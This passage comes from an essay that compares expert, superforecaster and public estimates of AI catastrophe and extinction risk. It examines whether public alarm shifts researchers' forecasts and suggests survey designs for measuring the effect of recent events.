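Linear interpolation between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 0.8% chance that a tenth of humanity will have died by September 2036. Hubinger's 10% for the same decade implies odds about 14 times as high, and he was forecasting the death of everyone. LEAP includes few employees of the leading AI companies, so its forecasts may not reflect what they know. Still, the gap shows that it would be misleading to treat the people who spoke in September as typical experts.

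The public was less worried than the experts about more ordinary disasters. The institute asked for the probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median answer was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The public's figure is odd because most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which would also kill more than 50 people. The samples differ, and LEAP's members of the public, whose views on AI's impact had barely changed in a year, are used to giving probabilities. But the contrast suggests that much of the apparent alarm in the *Politico* poll comes from asking people to choose a word instead of a number.

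### Does public alarm move researchers?

Public alarm doesn't seem to have raised researchers' risk estimates so far, though it could, since researchers read the same news as everyone else. That would create a loop in which experts alarm the public and the public's alarm makes the experts more certain. But in two comparisons, researchers' estimates moved the opposite way from public concern. Public concern jumped between late 2022 and August 2023, while ESPAI respondents' average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between the 2022 and 2023 waves. In late 2024, YouGov found only 36% of Americans concerned about extinction, probably down from 2023, when both liberals and conservatives had been above 40%. In the same few weeks, ESPAI respondents gave a higher median risk than the year before. Two comparisons can't settle the matter, and the questions were quite different.

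Public alarm can even be a good reason for a researcher to lower their estimate of risk. A forecaster who expects warnings to work should become less pessimistic when people listen to them, as three of the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration did.

The events of September 2026 may have had a stronger effect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. But that is an opinion about policy, and a single survey can't show whether anyone's risk estimate changed.

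AI Impacts could send the invitations to its next survey in random order over several weeks. If something like Coxon's resignation happened during that time, the researchers invited before and after it would be comparable, and a jump between the two groups' answers would be a fair measure of its effect. The Forecasting Research Institute is in a better position because it already has its panelists' risk forecasts from before July. Asking the same people again would show how far their forecasts have moved. If it had also asked them in August, it could have separated the effects of the incidents from those of the warnings.
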